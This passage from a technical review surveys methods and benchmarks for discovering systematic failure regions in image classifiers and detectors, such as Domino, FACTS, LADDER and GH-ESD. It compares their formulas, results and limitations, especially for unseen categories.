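A bandit that receives the same reward for every error tends to keep sampling from a group that contains many of them. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, trained a classifier on images of cats and dogs that included no black cats, then looked at the first five errors that an ideal version of the bandit would find. Most were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. A developer learns little from the fifth such picture, and a second failure region could go unnoticed.

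They propose rewarding *coverage* instead of the number of errors:

$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x, q)$$

S is the set of errors found so far, c_x is the model's confidence on test image x, and sim measures how alike two images are. Each image counts as explained to the extent that it resembles the nearest known error. Suppose six images, all with a confidence of 0.9, form two groups of three, with a similarity of 0.9 within a group and 0 between groups. The first error found in each group adds 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 2.52 to the total, and a second error in the same group adds only 0.09.

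Their algorithm picks the image with the highest expected gain in coverage and updates its estimate of each group's error rate after every check. On the cat and dog pictures, it achieved 46% more coverage than the bandit, but only 48% of the coverage a greedy search could achieve if it knew where all the errors were. The comparison with the bandit favours the new method, because the bandit was never designed to maximise coverage.

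Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, contradict Bansal and Weld's result. On the same four datasets, they found that checking the least confident images above the cutoff gave better coverage than Bansal and Weld's algorithm. Maurer and Bennette attribute this to the formula, which rewards errors that lie near confident predictions even if the model wasn't very confident on the errors themselves, so many easily found errors can outscore a few serious ones.

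They also point out that some confident errors are normal. A model that is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 is behaving as it should, and its mistakes may reveal no particular weakness. The useful question is whether errors are more common than the confidence implies:

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{x \in Q} (1 - c_x)}$$

Q is the set of checked images, and SDR stands for *standardized discovery ratio*. If the model in the run above had a confidence of 0.9 on all ten images, it should have made one mistake. It made seven, so the ratio is 7. Anyone who has checked a suspicious group can calculate this, though the ratio will be too high if they used the same checks to choose the group.

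Maurer and Bennette's own search gives larger rewards for errors the model made with more confidence, and subtracts a penalty if the errors found are far from most test images. On the cat and dog pictures, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage method and 1.6 times that of the bandit. All the methods did about equally well on two of the three text datasets, where the model was most overconfident just above the cutoff.

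### Letting a person steer the search

All these methods choose from images the developer already has. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, which instead lets a person search five billion web images from LAION-5B. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images. The tested model runs on them, and the user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic.

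The next search combines the topic with the failures. AdaVision mixes up to three of the marked images into one embedding q_i and blends it with the topic's text embedding q_t:

$$q = a\,q_i + b\,q_t, \qquad a = \frac{\sin(\alpha - \lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}, \quad b = \frac{\sin \lambda\alpha}{\sin\alpha}$$

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. When λ is near 0, the search finds images similar to the marked ones, and when it is near 1, the search stays close to the typed topic. AdaVision is more likely to mix in confident errors. A failure with a confidence of 0.95 has a selection weight of 1.95, compared with 0.05 for a correct prediction at the same confidence. Two small classifiers trained on the user's marks then move likely failures to the top of the results.

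GPT-3 suggests new topics based on those that have produced many failures. Some of its prompts ask for unusual varieties of an object, which is a direct way to come up with new subtypes. Poor suggestions do little harm because the user ignores them.

Forty people trained in machine learning tested AdaVision on image classification, object detection or captioning. Each had one round of 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and one with a plain version that only searched by topic. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Using it, 28 of the 40 found at least one topic with 8 to 10 failures, and 12 found two or more such topics. Using the plain version, 16 found at least one and one person found two or more. Among other failures, they found that a large vision transformer, ViT-H/14, tended to identify a microwave on any kitchen counter, and that Google's commercial detector missed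 stop signs partly covered in snow.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision's topics with descriptions from Domino, which clusters errors automatically. They retrieved new images for each description and measured how often the classifiers failed on them.

| Source of descriptions | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
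| Domino, captions from OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The researchers summarise AdaVision's advantage over Domino as two to three times, though it is slightly larger on ViT-H/14. The table leaves out Domino's nonsensical or irrelevant descriptions, which made up 62% of those from BERT and 33% of those from OFA. But AdaVision used about 20 minutes of a person's time per class and a vast image collection, while Domino had only ImageNet's validation images. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six classes.

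Gao and colleagues fixed many of the failures by retraining ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 topics. Its accuracy on new images of those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Retraining on 600 ordinary web images of the same classes raised accuracy on the topics to 82.5%, so about half the improvement didn't depend on finding the failures first.

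A search that moves towards failures can collect a narrower group of images than the group's name suggests, such as misclassified "dogs in snow" that are all huskies. *VLSlice*, a tool by Slyman, Kahng and Lee for studying biases in CLIP, addresses this by showing the user similar-looking images on which the model behaves in the opposite way. In one case, the user was collecting people with glasses whom CLIP associated with "CEO", and all of them looked male. The contrasting images showed women with glasses, for whom the association was weaker.

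### Can a model do the checking?

Vision-language models could check far more images than people, but they tag images less well. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) puts the quality of their tags at 50% to 80% of human performance. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time on ImageNet pictures with corrected labels, while the best ordinary classifier reached 90.0%.

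A checker has to be right where the tested model is wrong, so average accuracy isn't quite the right measure. On images whose single correct label differed from ImageNet's original one, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and the best classifier 26.8%. Confirming one proposed label is easier than choosing from 1,000 classes, and models newer than GPT-4o (2024) are probably better.

People make mistakes too. When Kisel and colleagues asked their trained annotators to look again at difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, the annotators adopted or added the model's answer in about half the cases. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the same group concludes that people and models together do better than either alone. The group also found that about 12% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong and a third of the images have more than one valid label, so a checker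 should look at the picture instead of trusting the stored label.

One way to combine them is to have the checking model check every prediction and a person review the ones it flags. In the opening example, 100 of the 10,000 confident predictions are wrong. If the model catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct predictions, it flags 575 images, including 80 errors. The person then finds an error about every seven images instead of every 100. But the 20 missed errors may all belong to one failure region that is also a blind spot for the checking model.

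An agent can also design its own tests. SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025), uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guess which property a vision model depends on, then generates or edits images to test the guess. To check its conclusion, it generates images with and without the property and compares the model's scores. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts again. It usually settles on an answer within two to four rounds. In one case, it found that a detector for driving scenes relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians.

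The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted weaknesses. A language model judged its descriptions closer to the truth than those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In a further test, SAIA found both planted properties in 80% of cases when a model needed the two together, but only 20% when either was enough. Each of these two percentages comes from only five models. The researchers think SAIA stopped searching after finding one property, a problem similar to the one Bansal and Weld described with the bandit. SAIA was also less accurate on unexpected weaknesses, perhaps because the language model's assumptions limited its guesses. The researchers expect it to be less reliable on rare objects that the image generator draws poorly.

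Reinforcement learning can also automate the search. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to ask questions about images that another model answers wrongly, then sorts the failures into types. *GH-ESD*, however, calls for closer work with people, because a list of machine-generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

Experiments on text give some idea of how to divide the work between people and algorithms. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments. After an annotator checked whether 2% to 10% of the errors belonged to a given group, an algorithm could sort the rest with competitive accuracy for several groups. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) had people and GPT-3.5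 explain confident errors and write new training examples based on the explanations. Retraining reduced confident errors by 22.4% with GPT-3.5's examples and by 15.8% with the human examples, and GPT-3.5's cost less than a tenth as much. People did better on some tasks that were familiar to them.

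## What do methods that start from labelled errors add?

A developer with a fully labelled test set doesn't have to choose which predictions to check. In the earlier example, a split by confidence put 60 of the 80 misclassified Dalmatians in the easy set. With labels, the developer can identify all 80 as errors and see which class the model mistook each one for.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, found a real case where this mattered in a classifier that looks for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Of the images without effusion, 38% were taken from front to back, which gives less clear pictures but suits patients too ill to stand. These images made up 55% of the errors, which works out to an error rate of about 18%, compared with 9% for the rest. The images on which the classifier was least confident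 didn't show this pattern.

### A boundary between right and wrong

For each class, Jain and colleagues compute CLIP embeddings of labelled images that the model wasn't trained on. They then fit a flat boundary that best separates the images the model classified correctly from those it classified incorrectly. The direction w, perpendicular to this boundary and pointing towards the correct predictions, represents the failure. Images far from the boundary on the incorrect side are typical examples of the failure.

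The same direction ranks descriptions. If c is the embedding of a specific caption, such as "a photo of a beaver", and r is that of a general caption for the class, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = w \cdot \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}$$

Subtracting r leaves only what the specific caption adds, and the caption with the most negative score best describes the failure. The boundary's accuracy on further images shows how consistent the failure is, because errors with nothing in common are hard to separate from correct predictions.

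Jain and colleagues ran a test that comes close to the case of a new subtype. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes with five subtypes each, and they removed most of the training images of one subtype per class, such as beavers in "aquatic mammals". Their method ranked the caption for that subtype first among the five in 80% of the classes, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the model had still trained on a few beavers, and the five captions always included the right one.

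The main weakness is that each class gets only one direction. If a model fails on both Dalmatians and dogs in snow, the boundary will probably follow the larger group or fall somewhere between the two.

### Grouping by image, label and prediction

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search for several failures at once with a *mixture model*. It assumes that every image belongs to one of 25 hidden groups, each with its own typical embedding, mix of correct labels and mix of predictions. An algorithm adjusts the groups to make the observed data as likely as possible:

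$$\ell = \sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, \big[P(y_i \mid S_j)\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here z_i is the CLIP embedding of image i, y_i is its correct label, ŷ_i is the model's prediction, and S_j is group j. The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the image's appearance.

Suppose two equally large groups contain only dogs, and the model labels 10% of the dogs in group A and 80% of those in group B as cats. Another dog, also labelled a cat, has an embedding that is 20 times as likely under A as under B. With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, so A is favoured by 20 to 1. With γ = 1, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1, because the wrong prediction is eight times as likely under B. With γ = 10, the value used in the experiments, that factor of eight is raised to the tenth power, which is about a billion, so the dog is assigned to B.

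A high γ therefore produces groups whose images share a type of error but may look different. If γ is low, the images in each group look alike, but the model may do well on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the groups seem incoherent. They also tried adding the model's loss to the embedding as an extra dimension, but this often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it.

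Domino returns the groups in which labels and predictions differ most. To describe a group, it subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class from the average embedding of the group, then finds the phrase that best matches the difference. For ImageNet pictures, the candidate phrases came from the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

Domino identified 36% of the failure regions across 1,235 tests with known failures in photographs, medical scans and brain recordings. Some failures involved rare subtypes that made up only 1% to 10% of their class in the training data. For the rare subtypes in photographs, Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 34.7% of cases and among the top ten in 57.4%. Rare subtypes were generally harder to find than failures due to shortcuts or wrong training labels.

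*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) applies the same design to chest X-rays and adds written reports and technical metadata to the embeddings. In one test, side views made up only 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart. *Precision@10*, the share of a discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted failure region, was 0.62 with images alone and 0.91 with metadata alone. However, the metadata already recorded the view, which was the cause of the failures in this test. When the planted problem was wrong training labels, metadata alone scored only 0.36.

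### Tags before groups

Grouping by embedding assumes that neighbouring images share a meaning. Rezaei and colleagues checked this on photographs of faces and birds with annotated attributes. They found that images with many attributes in common could lie far apart, while close neighbours might share none. Rezaei and colleagues therefore designed PRIME to start with words. An image-tagging model lists what each picture shows, such as "grass" or "snow", and a program tries combinations of up to four tags within each class. A combination S counts as a failure if it meets two conditions:

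$$A_S \le A_c - a \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{S \setminus t} \ge A_S + b \;\text{ for every tag } t \text{ in } S$$

A_c is the model's accuracy on the whole class, and A_S is its accuracy on the images with all the tags in S. The first condition requires a large drop from A_c to A_S. If the threshold a is 30 percentage points, the earlier example of foxes in dry grass meets this condition, because accuracy on them is 34 points lower than on foxes in general.

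The second condition keeps out irrelevant tags by requiring that removing any one tag raises accuracy by at least b, which is 10 points for pairs of tags and 5 for sets of three. For example, accuracy on apes fell from 86.23% to 41.88% when the tags "black", "hang" and "branch" all applied, and it was higher for pictures with only one or two of them.

On Living-17, this search found 132 failure regions in under five minutes. A class with 100 tags has about four million combinations of up to four tags, so a few of the results could be due to chance. PRIME requires a minimum number of images per combination, 30 in this case. Rezaei and colleagues also found similar drops in accuracy on new images with the same tags.

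### Exaggerating a shortcut before looking for it

A large network can memorise the exceptions in its training data, which hides its reliance on a shortcut. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) studied this with pictures from NICO++ in which each of six settings was paired with one class about 95% of the time, for example grass with birds. An ordinary network's training accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between typical pictures and exceptions.

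FACTS deliberately trains a more biased network by adding a strong penalty on large weights:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(h_W(x), y)\big] + \lambda \lVert W \rVert$$

The penalty discourages complicated rules, so the network h_W tends to learn a simple one like "grass means bird". This widened the gap to 23 points. FACTS chooses the λ that makes the probability of the correct label vary most within each class, a sign that the network separates typical pictures from exceptions.

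It then fits a separate mixture model for each class, using a formula like Domino's but with the biased network's full list of logits in place of the predicted label. On those NICO++ pictures, its Precision@10 was 0.62, compared with 0.27 for Domino. Using only the logits gave 0.58, and using only the CLIP embeddings gave 0.38, so most of the information came from the biased network.

However, the developer doesn't plan to use that network, and it may rely on a shortcut that the original mostly avoids. FACTS also looks only for misleading correlations, so it suits the white dogs from the earlier example better than a breed the model misses for some other reason.

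### Letting a language model write the hypotheses

LADDER, by contrast, examines the original network. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, first learn a projection π that converts the tested model's features Φ(x) into CLIP-style image embeddings. For each class, they subtract the average for wrong predictions from the average for right ones:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{right}}\, \pi(\Phi(x)) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\, \pi(\Phi(x))$$

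A search through image captions or radiology reports then returns the sentences closest to Δ. These sentences should describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. For a classifier of collapsed lungs, several of the sentences mentioned chest tubes, which doctors use to treat the condition.

GPT-4o reads the top 100 or 200 sentences and proposes properties the model may rely on, with several test sentences for each. LADDER measures how well every image in the class matches those sentences and collects the poor matches, which probably lack the property. If this group's error rate is at least 10% above that of the whole class, LADDER counts it as a failure region. In this case, the region would be patients with a collapsed lung but no tube.

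The language model takes only text as input, and all the experiments together cost about $28. It can also detect relations that a list of tags would miss. In an artificial dataset, one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and GPT-4o inferred from the captions that the classifier relied on the boxes' positions. On medical images, Ghosh and colleagues report a 50% improvement in Precision@10 over Domino and FACTS.

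The direction of the subtraction is a drawback for unseen categories. If a model recognises terriers but misses Dalmatians, the sentences will describe terriers. The resulting hypothesis might be that the model relies on shaggy coats, which would be useful to know but wouldn't identify the missing breed.

### Checking hypotheses on parts of an image

All of these methods evaluate whole images, but an object detector can find nine cars in a picture and miss the tenth. *GH-ESD*, which Apple researchers first released as SliceLens in December 2025, examines each object separately. It compares the detector's output with labelled boxes or outlines and collects correct detections, missed objects and false alarms.

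A language model generates hypotheses about difficult cases, such as "bicycle at night", from a short description of the task. A vision-language model also describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns properties that recur in these descriptions into further hypotheses.

The vision-language model then answers whether each hypothesis h fits each region u. Its logits for "yes" and "no" give a matching score:

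$$c_h(u) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. GH-ESD sorts the regions that score above 0.5 by score, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. The hypothesis passes if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. For example, an error rate that rises from 40% at a score of 0.6 to 60% at 0.9 has a slope of 0.67.

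The hypothesis "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend, and there were too few cars behind trees to judge that hypothesis. Taking the steepest of many slopes seems likely to let some chance trends pass, since a window can contain as few as five regions. But a stricter test requiring a strong and statistically significant rank correlation gave almost the same result, with an F1 score of 0.78 instead of 0.77.

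To evaluate GH-ESD, three computer vision researchers defined 21 types of detection failure, and annotators matched them to real errors. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, while those from image descriptions scored 0.21. The benchmark is cleaner than real data because its creators replaced all predictions outside the defined failures with correct ones.

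Judging regions instead of whole images also avoids a problem that may have concealed errors on rickshaws in Csurka and colleagues' results. For "faces partially hidden by objects", GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.80 when applied to individual faces and 0.60 when applied to whole images.

### Searching the model's own concepts

Konforti and colleagues presented CB-SLICE in May 2026. It works on a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from them. A developer can therefore change one concept and recompute the predicted class.

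CB-SLICE first looks for concepts with a strong influence on the misclassified images. For concept i, with predicted probability ĉ_i, the influence is

$$T_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D\big(\hat{y}_{c_i=0} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\, D\big(\hat{y}_{c_i=1} \,\Vert\, \hat{y}\big)$$

Here ŷ is the original list of class probabilities, the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the lists after setting the concept to absent or present, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists differ. Suppose a model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.3 and "water bird" 0.6. If setting the concept to absent lowers "water bird" to 0.5 and setting it to present raises it to 0.9, then T is 0.7 × 0.020 + 0.3 × 0.226, or about 0.08. A concept with no effect on the class probabilities scores 0.

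The method then groups the misclassified images by their logits for the most influential concepts. Extra terms in the objective favour groups whose images share both the correct concepts and the predicted ones. Finally, the method changes each concept again and describes each group by the concepts whose changes most affect an image's membership of it. On four datasets with known biases, Konforti and colleagues report a Precision@10 between 0.78 and 1.00.

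The description also shows whether the model predicted each concept correctly. On Waterbirds, one group contained land birds that the model labelled as water birds, mainly because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. A description based only on the background would have missed this, and the model was still right on about 80% of land birds on water.

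In other groups, the model predicted all the key concepts correctly but still chose the wrong class. This usually means the combination of concepts was rare in training. One such group was men with blond hair and no big nose. About 1.5% of the men had this combination, compared with 22% of the women.

CB-SLICE groups only errors, so its output doesn't show how often the model is right on similar images. Plumb and colleagues warned about this with their zebra example. A developer has to count the correct predictions separately, as Konforti and colleagues did for the land birds.

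### Which labels are necessary, and what can they reveal?

None of these methods can confirm a weakness on an unseen category unless the labelled test set contains that category. A test set split at random from the training collection will usually lack the same categories, so the developer needs labelled images from wherever the model will be used. For a new subtype, the ordinary class label is enough. An annotator can write "dog" without knowing the breed.

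A new class is harder for these methods because the model can't predict it. Even if the developer labels its images "other", every prediction on them is wrong, so several methods have no correct predictions to compare with the errors. The table shows what to expect from each method's design, but few of these cases have been tested directly.

| Method | Labels | New subtype in the test set | New class in the test set |
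|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Class | Yes, if it is the class's main failure | No, there are no right predictions to separate from the wrong ones |
| Domino | Class | Yes, though rare ones are hard to find | Yes, with the label "other" |
| PRIME | Class | Yes, if the tagging model names it and it is common enough | No, accuracy is already zero |
| FACTS | Class, for training and test images | Mainly if a shortcut causes the errors | It can group the images but not rank the groups by accuracy |
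| LADDER | Class, plus a collection of captions or reports | Yes, but it describes what the subtype lacks | No, there are no right predictions to average |
| GH-ESD | Class and position of each object | Yes, if a hypothesis mentions it | Yes, as false alarms |
| CB-SLICE | Class and concepts, for training and test images | Yes, if the concepts can describe it | Possibly, with the label "other" and suitable concepts |

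Some of the "no" entries have a simple workaround. The developer can group images by the model's predicted class instead of their correct class, then compare the real cats with everything else the model labels "cat". A group of rabbits would then stand out as errors, as it would in Lakkaraju and colleagues' search.

Object detection handles new classes more easily because a detector can correctly leave an object unmarked. If annotators have marked every truck, a "truck" box around a dumpster is an error even if nobody has labelled the dumpster. (Dumpsters may still have appeared, unlabelled, in the detector's training pictures, so they aren't necessarily an unseen category.)

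### Does an outside model misstate the reasons?

Konforti and colleagues object to using CLIP or a captioning model to describe failures. Such a model has no connection to how the tested model reaches its answers, so its description may get the cause wrong, and it may add its own biases. For one group of misclassified women in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, a caption-based method gave "native" as a keyword for the errors and Domino gave "man", neither of which is a believable explanation. The comparison was a little unfair to Domino, though, because Domino had to describe groups that CB-SLICE had formed.

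The evidence favours using an outside model's features to find the groups. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP embeddings with the tested classifier's own features, Precision@10 on photographs fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when a shortcut caused the errors, probably because a model that relies on a property also has to represent it. Jain and colleagues also caution against using the model's own features, because a network may memorise a few rare training images and represent them differently from new images of the same kind.

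The case for using an outside model is stronger when categories are unseen. For example, the features of Li and colleagues' three-class network contain little that could identify a group of dogs. Similarly, CB-SLICE can't use "spotted coat" to describe Dalmatians if the phrase isn't on the concept bottleneck model's list of concepts.

The objection is strongest when a description claims to give a cause. A developer can check the claim "the model often fails on Dalmatians" by running the tested model on more Dalmatians, whichever model suggested the word. More evidence is needed to show that the model fails because of the spots. CB-SLICE can provide some by changing a concept and recomputing the answer, but the result applies to the concept bottleneck model. A developer with an ordinary network would have to replace it with such a model or build one on top of it. LADDER is a compromise because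 it starts from the tested model's features but translates them into CLIP's space before choosing words.

Image editing is a more direct test that works with any classifier. The developer can remove the spots from pictures of misclassified Dalmatians and rerun the original model. If it now predicts "dog" much more often, and similar edits that leave the spots in place don't have this effect, the spots probably contributed to the errors.

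## How do discovery methods fare on benchmarks and with people?

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers usually test discovery methods by planting a weakness themselves. For example, they remove most of the Dalmatians from the training data, check that the model now does badly on Dalmatians, and see whether the method returns a group of Dalmatian images. On the largest benchmark of this kind, the discovery method Domino recovered about a third of the planted failures. In a separate study, people who looked at Domino's groups described a real weakness about three times in four, but they often disagreed about what the images in a group had in common.

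### Planted failures

Eyuboglu and colleagues built the benchmark to test Domino. Each of its 1,235 settings has a dataset, a trained model and a known failure region where the model's accuracy is at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. The methods search one set of images, and the researchers score the resulting groups on another.

The table shows the three kinds of planted failure. The last two columns, for photographs only, show how often Domino ranked the region's exact name, or a synonym, first or in the top ten.

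| Kind of failure | What the researchers changed in the training data | Settings | Name ranked first | Name in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subtype | The subtype makes up 1–10% of its class | 202 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Shortcut | Another property correlates with the class (0.2 to 0.8) | 706 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 1–30% of a subtype's labels are wrong | 327 | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Domino scored 36% across all settings, 12 percentage points above the best earlier method. The paper's headline figure for descriptions is an exact name in 35% of settings, which matches the result for rare subtypes.

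More than half of the settings test shortcuts, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on those. Domino's design also helped least in these settings. On shortcut failures in photographs, its mixture model did worse than a very simple baseline that groups images by their correct and predicted labels, so that all dogs misclassified as cats form one group. On the other two kinds of failure, the mixture model scored about twice as high as GEORGE, the next-best method.

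Rare subtypes come closest to unseen categories, but failures on unseen categories could be easier or harder to find. A model that has never trained on Dalmatians should do worse on them than one that has trained on a few, which makes the failure easier to notice. But the benchmark draws its training and search images from the same source, so a subtype missing from the training images would also be missing from the search images. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well a method would work for a developer who searches new images in which the unseen subtype is common.

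The score can also underrate a method, because a trained model has weaknesses that nobody planted and a method gets no credit for finding them. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated models whose predictions were right 40% of the time inside the planted region and 75% outside it (80% for medical data), with the other errors scattered at random. Methods often scored higher on the simulated models, though the accuracy gap was probably also larger than in many trained models.

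### Scoring the ten most typical images

Most of these comparisons use Precision@10. Let S_i be one of N planted regions and T_j the ten images that best represent group j. The score is

$$\text{P@10} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \frac{|T_j \cap S_i|}{10}$$

If one group's top ten includes seven Dalmatians and no other group has more than two, the score for the Dalmatian region is 0.7.

The formula uses the best group for each region, which inflates the scores of random groups. Suppose a region makes up a sixth of the images. Ten images drawn at random include 1.7 from the region on average, but the best of ten such draws includes about 3.6, so a method that has found nothing can score 0.36.

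The formula also ignores every image after the tenth, so a group of 500 images could score 1.0 with only ten Dalmatians in it. To account for this, Konforti and colleagues add a second score, the share of the whole matched group that belongs to the planted region.

It isn't clear which kind of failure is hardest to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that methods generally did worst on rare subtypes. But Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, ran Domino on the 886 publicly available settings and found that it did worst on shortcuts. Its Precision@10 was 52.5% for rare subtypes, 51.7% for wrong labels and 36.2% for shortcuts. The public shortcut settings all use photographs of faces, while the other two kinds use ImageNet, so the gap may come from the images rather than the kind of failure.

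### Simple clusters against trained ones

Csurka and colleagues used the same score to compare their split-and-cluster step with Domino and FACTS on NICO++. For each of six classes, a method had to recover the five settings that rarely occurred with that class in training, such as water for birds.

The researchers split each class into hard and easy images by the model's probability for the correct class, then divided each set into five clusters. This split requires labels, so the comparison doesn't test their unlabelled search. It also evaluates only the groups, not the sentences that describe them.

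They used two sets of images. In the biased set, as in the training data, nearly every picture shows a class in its usual setting. The unbiased set has 50 pictures of each class in each setting. The table gives Precision@10 in percent for models trained at the highest level of bias, nominally a 95% correlation between class and setting.

| Groups formed on | Tested on | Random | Domino | FACTS | Split-and-cluster |
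|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 33.0 | 52.7 | 68.9 | 55.3 |
| Unbiased | Biased | 14.6 | 22.3 | 39.9 | 66.1 |
| Biased | Unbiased | 33.0 | 17.4 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| Biased | Biased | 14.6 | 25.6 | 34.4 | 46.5 |

FACTS did best in both comparisons with an unbiased test set, and the simple method did best in both with a biased one. Domino did worse than random when groups were formed on biased images and tested on unbiased ones. This setup is the closest to ordinary practice, where a developer has validation images like the training data and wants to know about failures on other kinds of images.

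Csurka and colleagues attribute FACTS's strong result in that row to the information it uses. A model trained mostly on mammals among rocks gives a high "mammal" probability to almost anything among rocks. FACTS uses the probabilities of all six classes, so a high "mammal" score for a plant indicates that the plant is among rocks. The simple method uses only the probability of the correct class. It also had to form its clusters from a biased set with only two to seven pictures of each unusual combination.

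Those small numbers make the results on biased test images hard to interpret. If a combination has only three pictures, no group's top ten can contain more than three of them. The average on the biased set couldn't exceed about 35% under the published formula, yet the table has scores up to 66.1%. The code may divide by the number of available pictures when there are fewer than ten. If so, scores on the two test sets are not on the same scale.

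Csurka and colleagues could not reproduce FACTS's published results with its public code, so they averaged three runs of their own. When they formed groups on biased images and tested them on unbiased ones, FACTS scored below its published 0.62 and Domino below its published 0.27, but FACTS still led by a wide margin.

### When every blind spot is known

Precision@10 can't measure how many of a method's groups are false alarms, because a group that matches no planted region might be a real weakness. Plumb and colleagues solved this with SpotCheck, which generates simple drawings and lets them control every property. A network classifies each drawing by whether it contains a square. The drawings vary in properties such as the background, the presence of a circle, and the colour and texture of the shapes.

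A blind spot is a combination of these properties, such as small orange circles on a grey background. The researchers planted each blind spot by mislabeling every training image with that combination. They made 100 models with one to three blind spots each, and confirmed that accuracy was near zero inside the blind spots and about 99% elsewhere.

A returned group counts as part of a blind spot if at least 80% of its images belong to that blind spot. The blind spot counts as found if such groups together cover at least 80% of it. Suppose a blind spot has 100 images. One returned group of 50 includes 45 of them, and another group of 40 contains only blind-spot images that aren't in the first group. Together they cover 85% of the blind spot, so the method has found it. The *false discovery rate* is the share of returned groups that aren't part of any blind spot.

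The researchers then planted blind spots, such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" for an animal detector, in models trained on COCO photographs. They lowered both thresholds to 50% because this task was harder.

| Method | Blind spots found, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
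| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a network trained to resist small image changes. Plumb and colleagues introduced PlaneSpot in the same paper. It reduces the tested model's own features to two dimensions, then clusters the images by their position in that space and the model's confidence.

Every method found far fewer blind spots in photographs than in drawings of squares, even with lower thresholds. Domino and Spotlight also swapped places in the ranking, partly because Domino uses CLIP, which was trained on photographs rather than such drawings.

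Methods did worse when a model had more blind spots, and a large part of their failures came from merging several blind spots into one group. Domino's benchmark mostly tests one planted failure at a time, so its scores may be too optimistic for real models. Most methods also did worse on blind spots with longer definitions, which cover fewer images. All the methods had trouble when the definition included the position of the square.

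The low false discovery rates are less reassuring than they look because they come from an unusually clean test. When a model is almost always wrong inside a blind spot and almost always right outside it, chance produces few groups that look like blind spots. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate the rate for photographs, because models trained on them probably have natural blind spots too.

Planting a blind spot by mislabelling images also differs from leaving a category out of training. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to learn what distinguishes the blind spot, so its features should contain that information. Leaving Dalmatians out of training creates no such need to learn about spots. Mislabelling therefore probably favours PlaneSpot, which relies on the network's features. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted blind spots behave like natural ones.

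### Failures that nobody annotated

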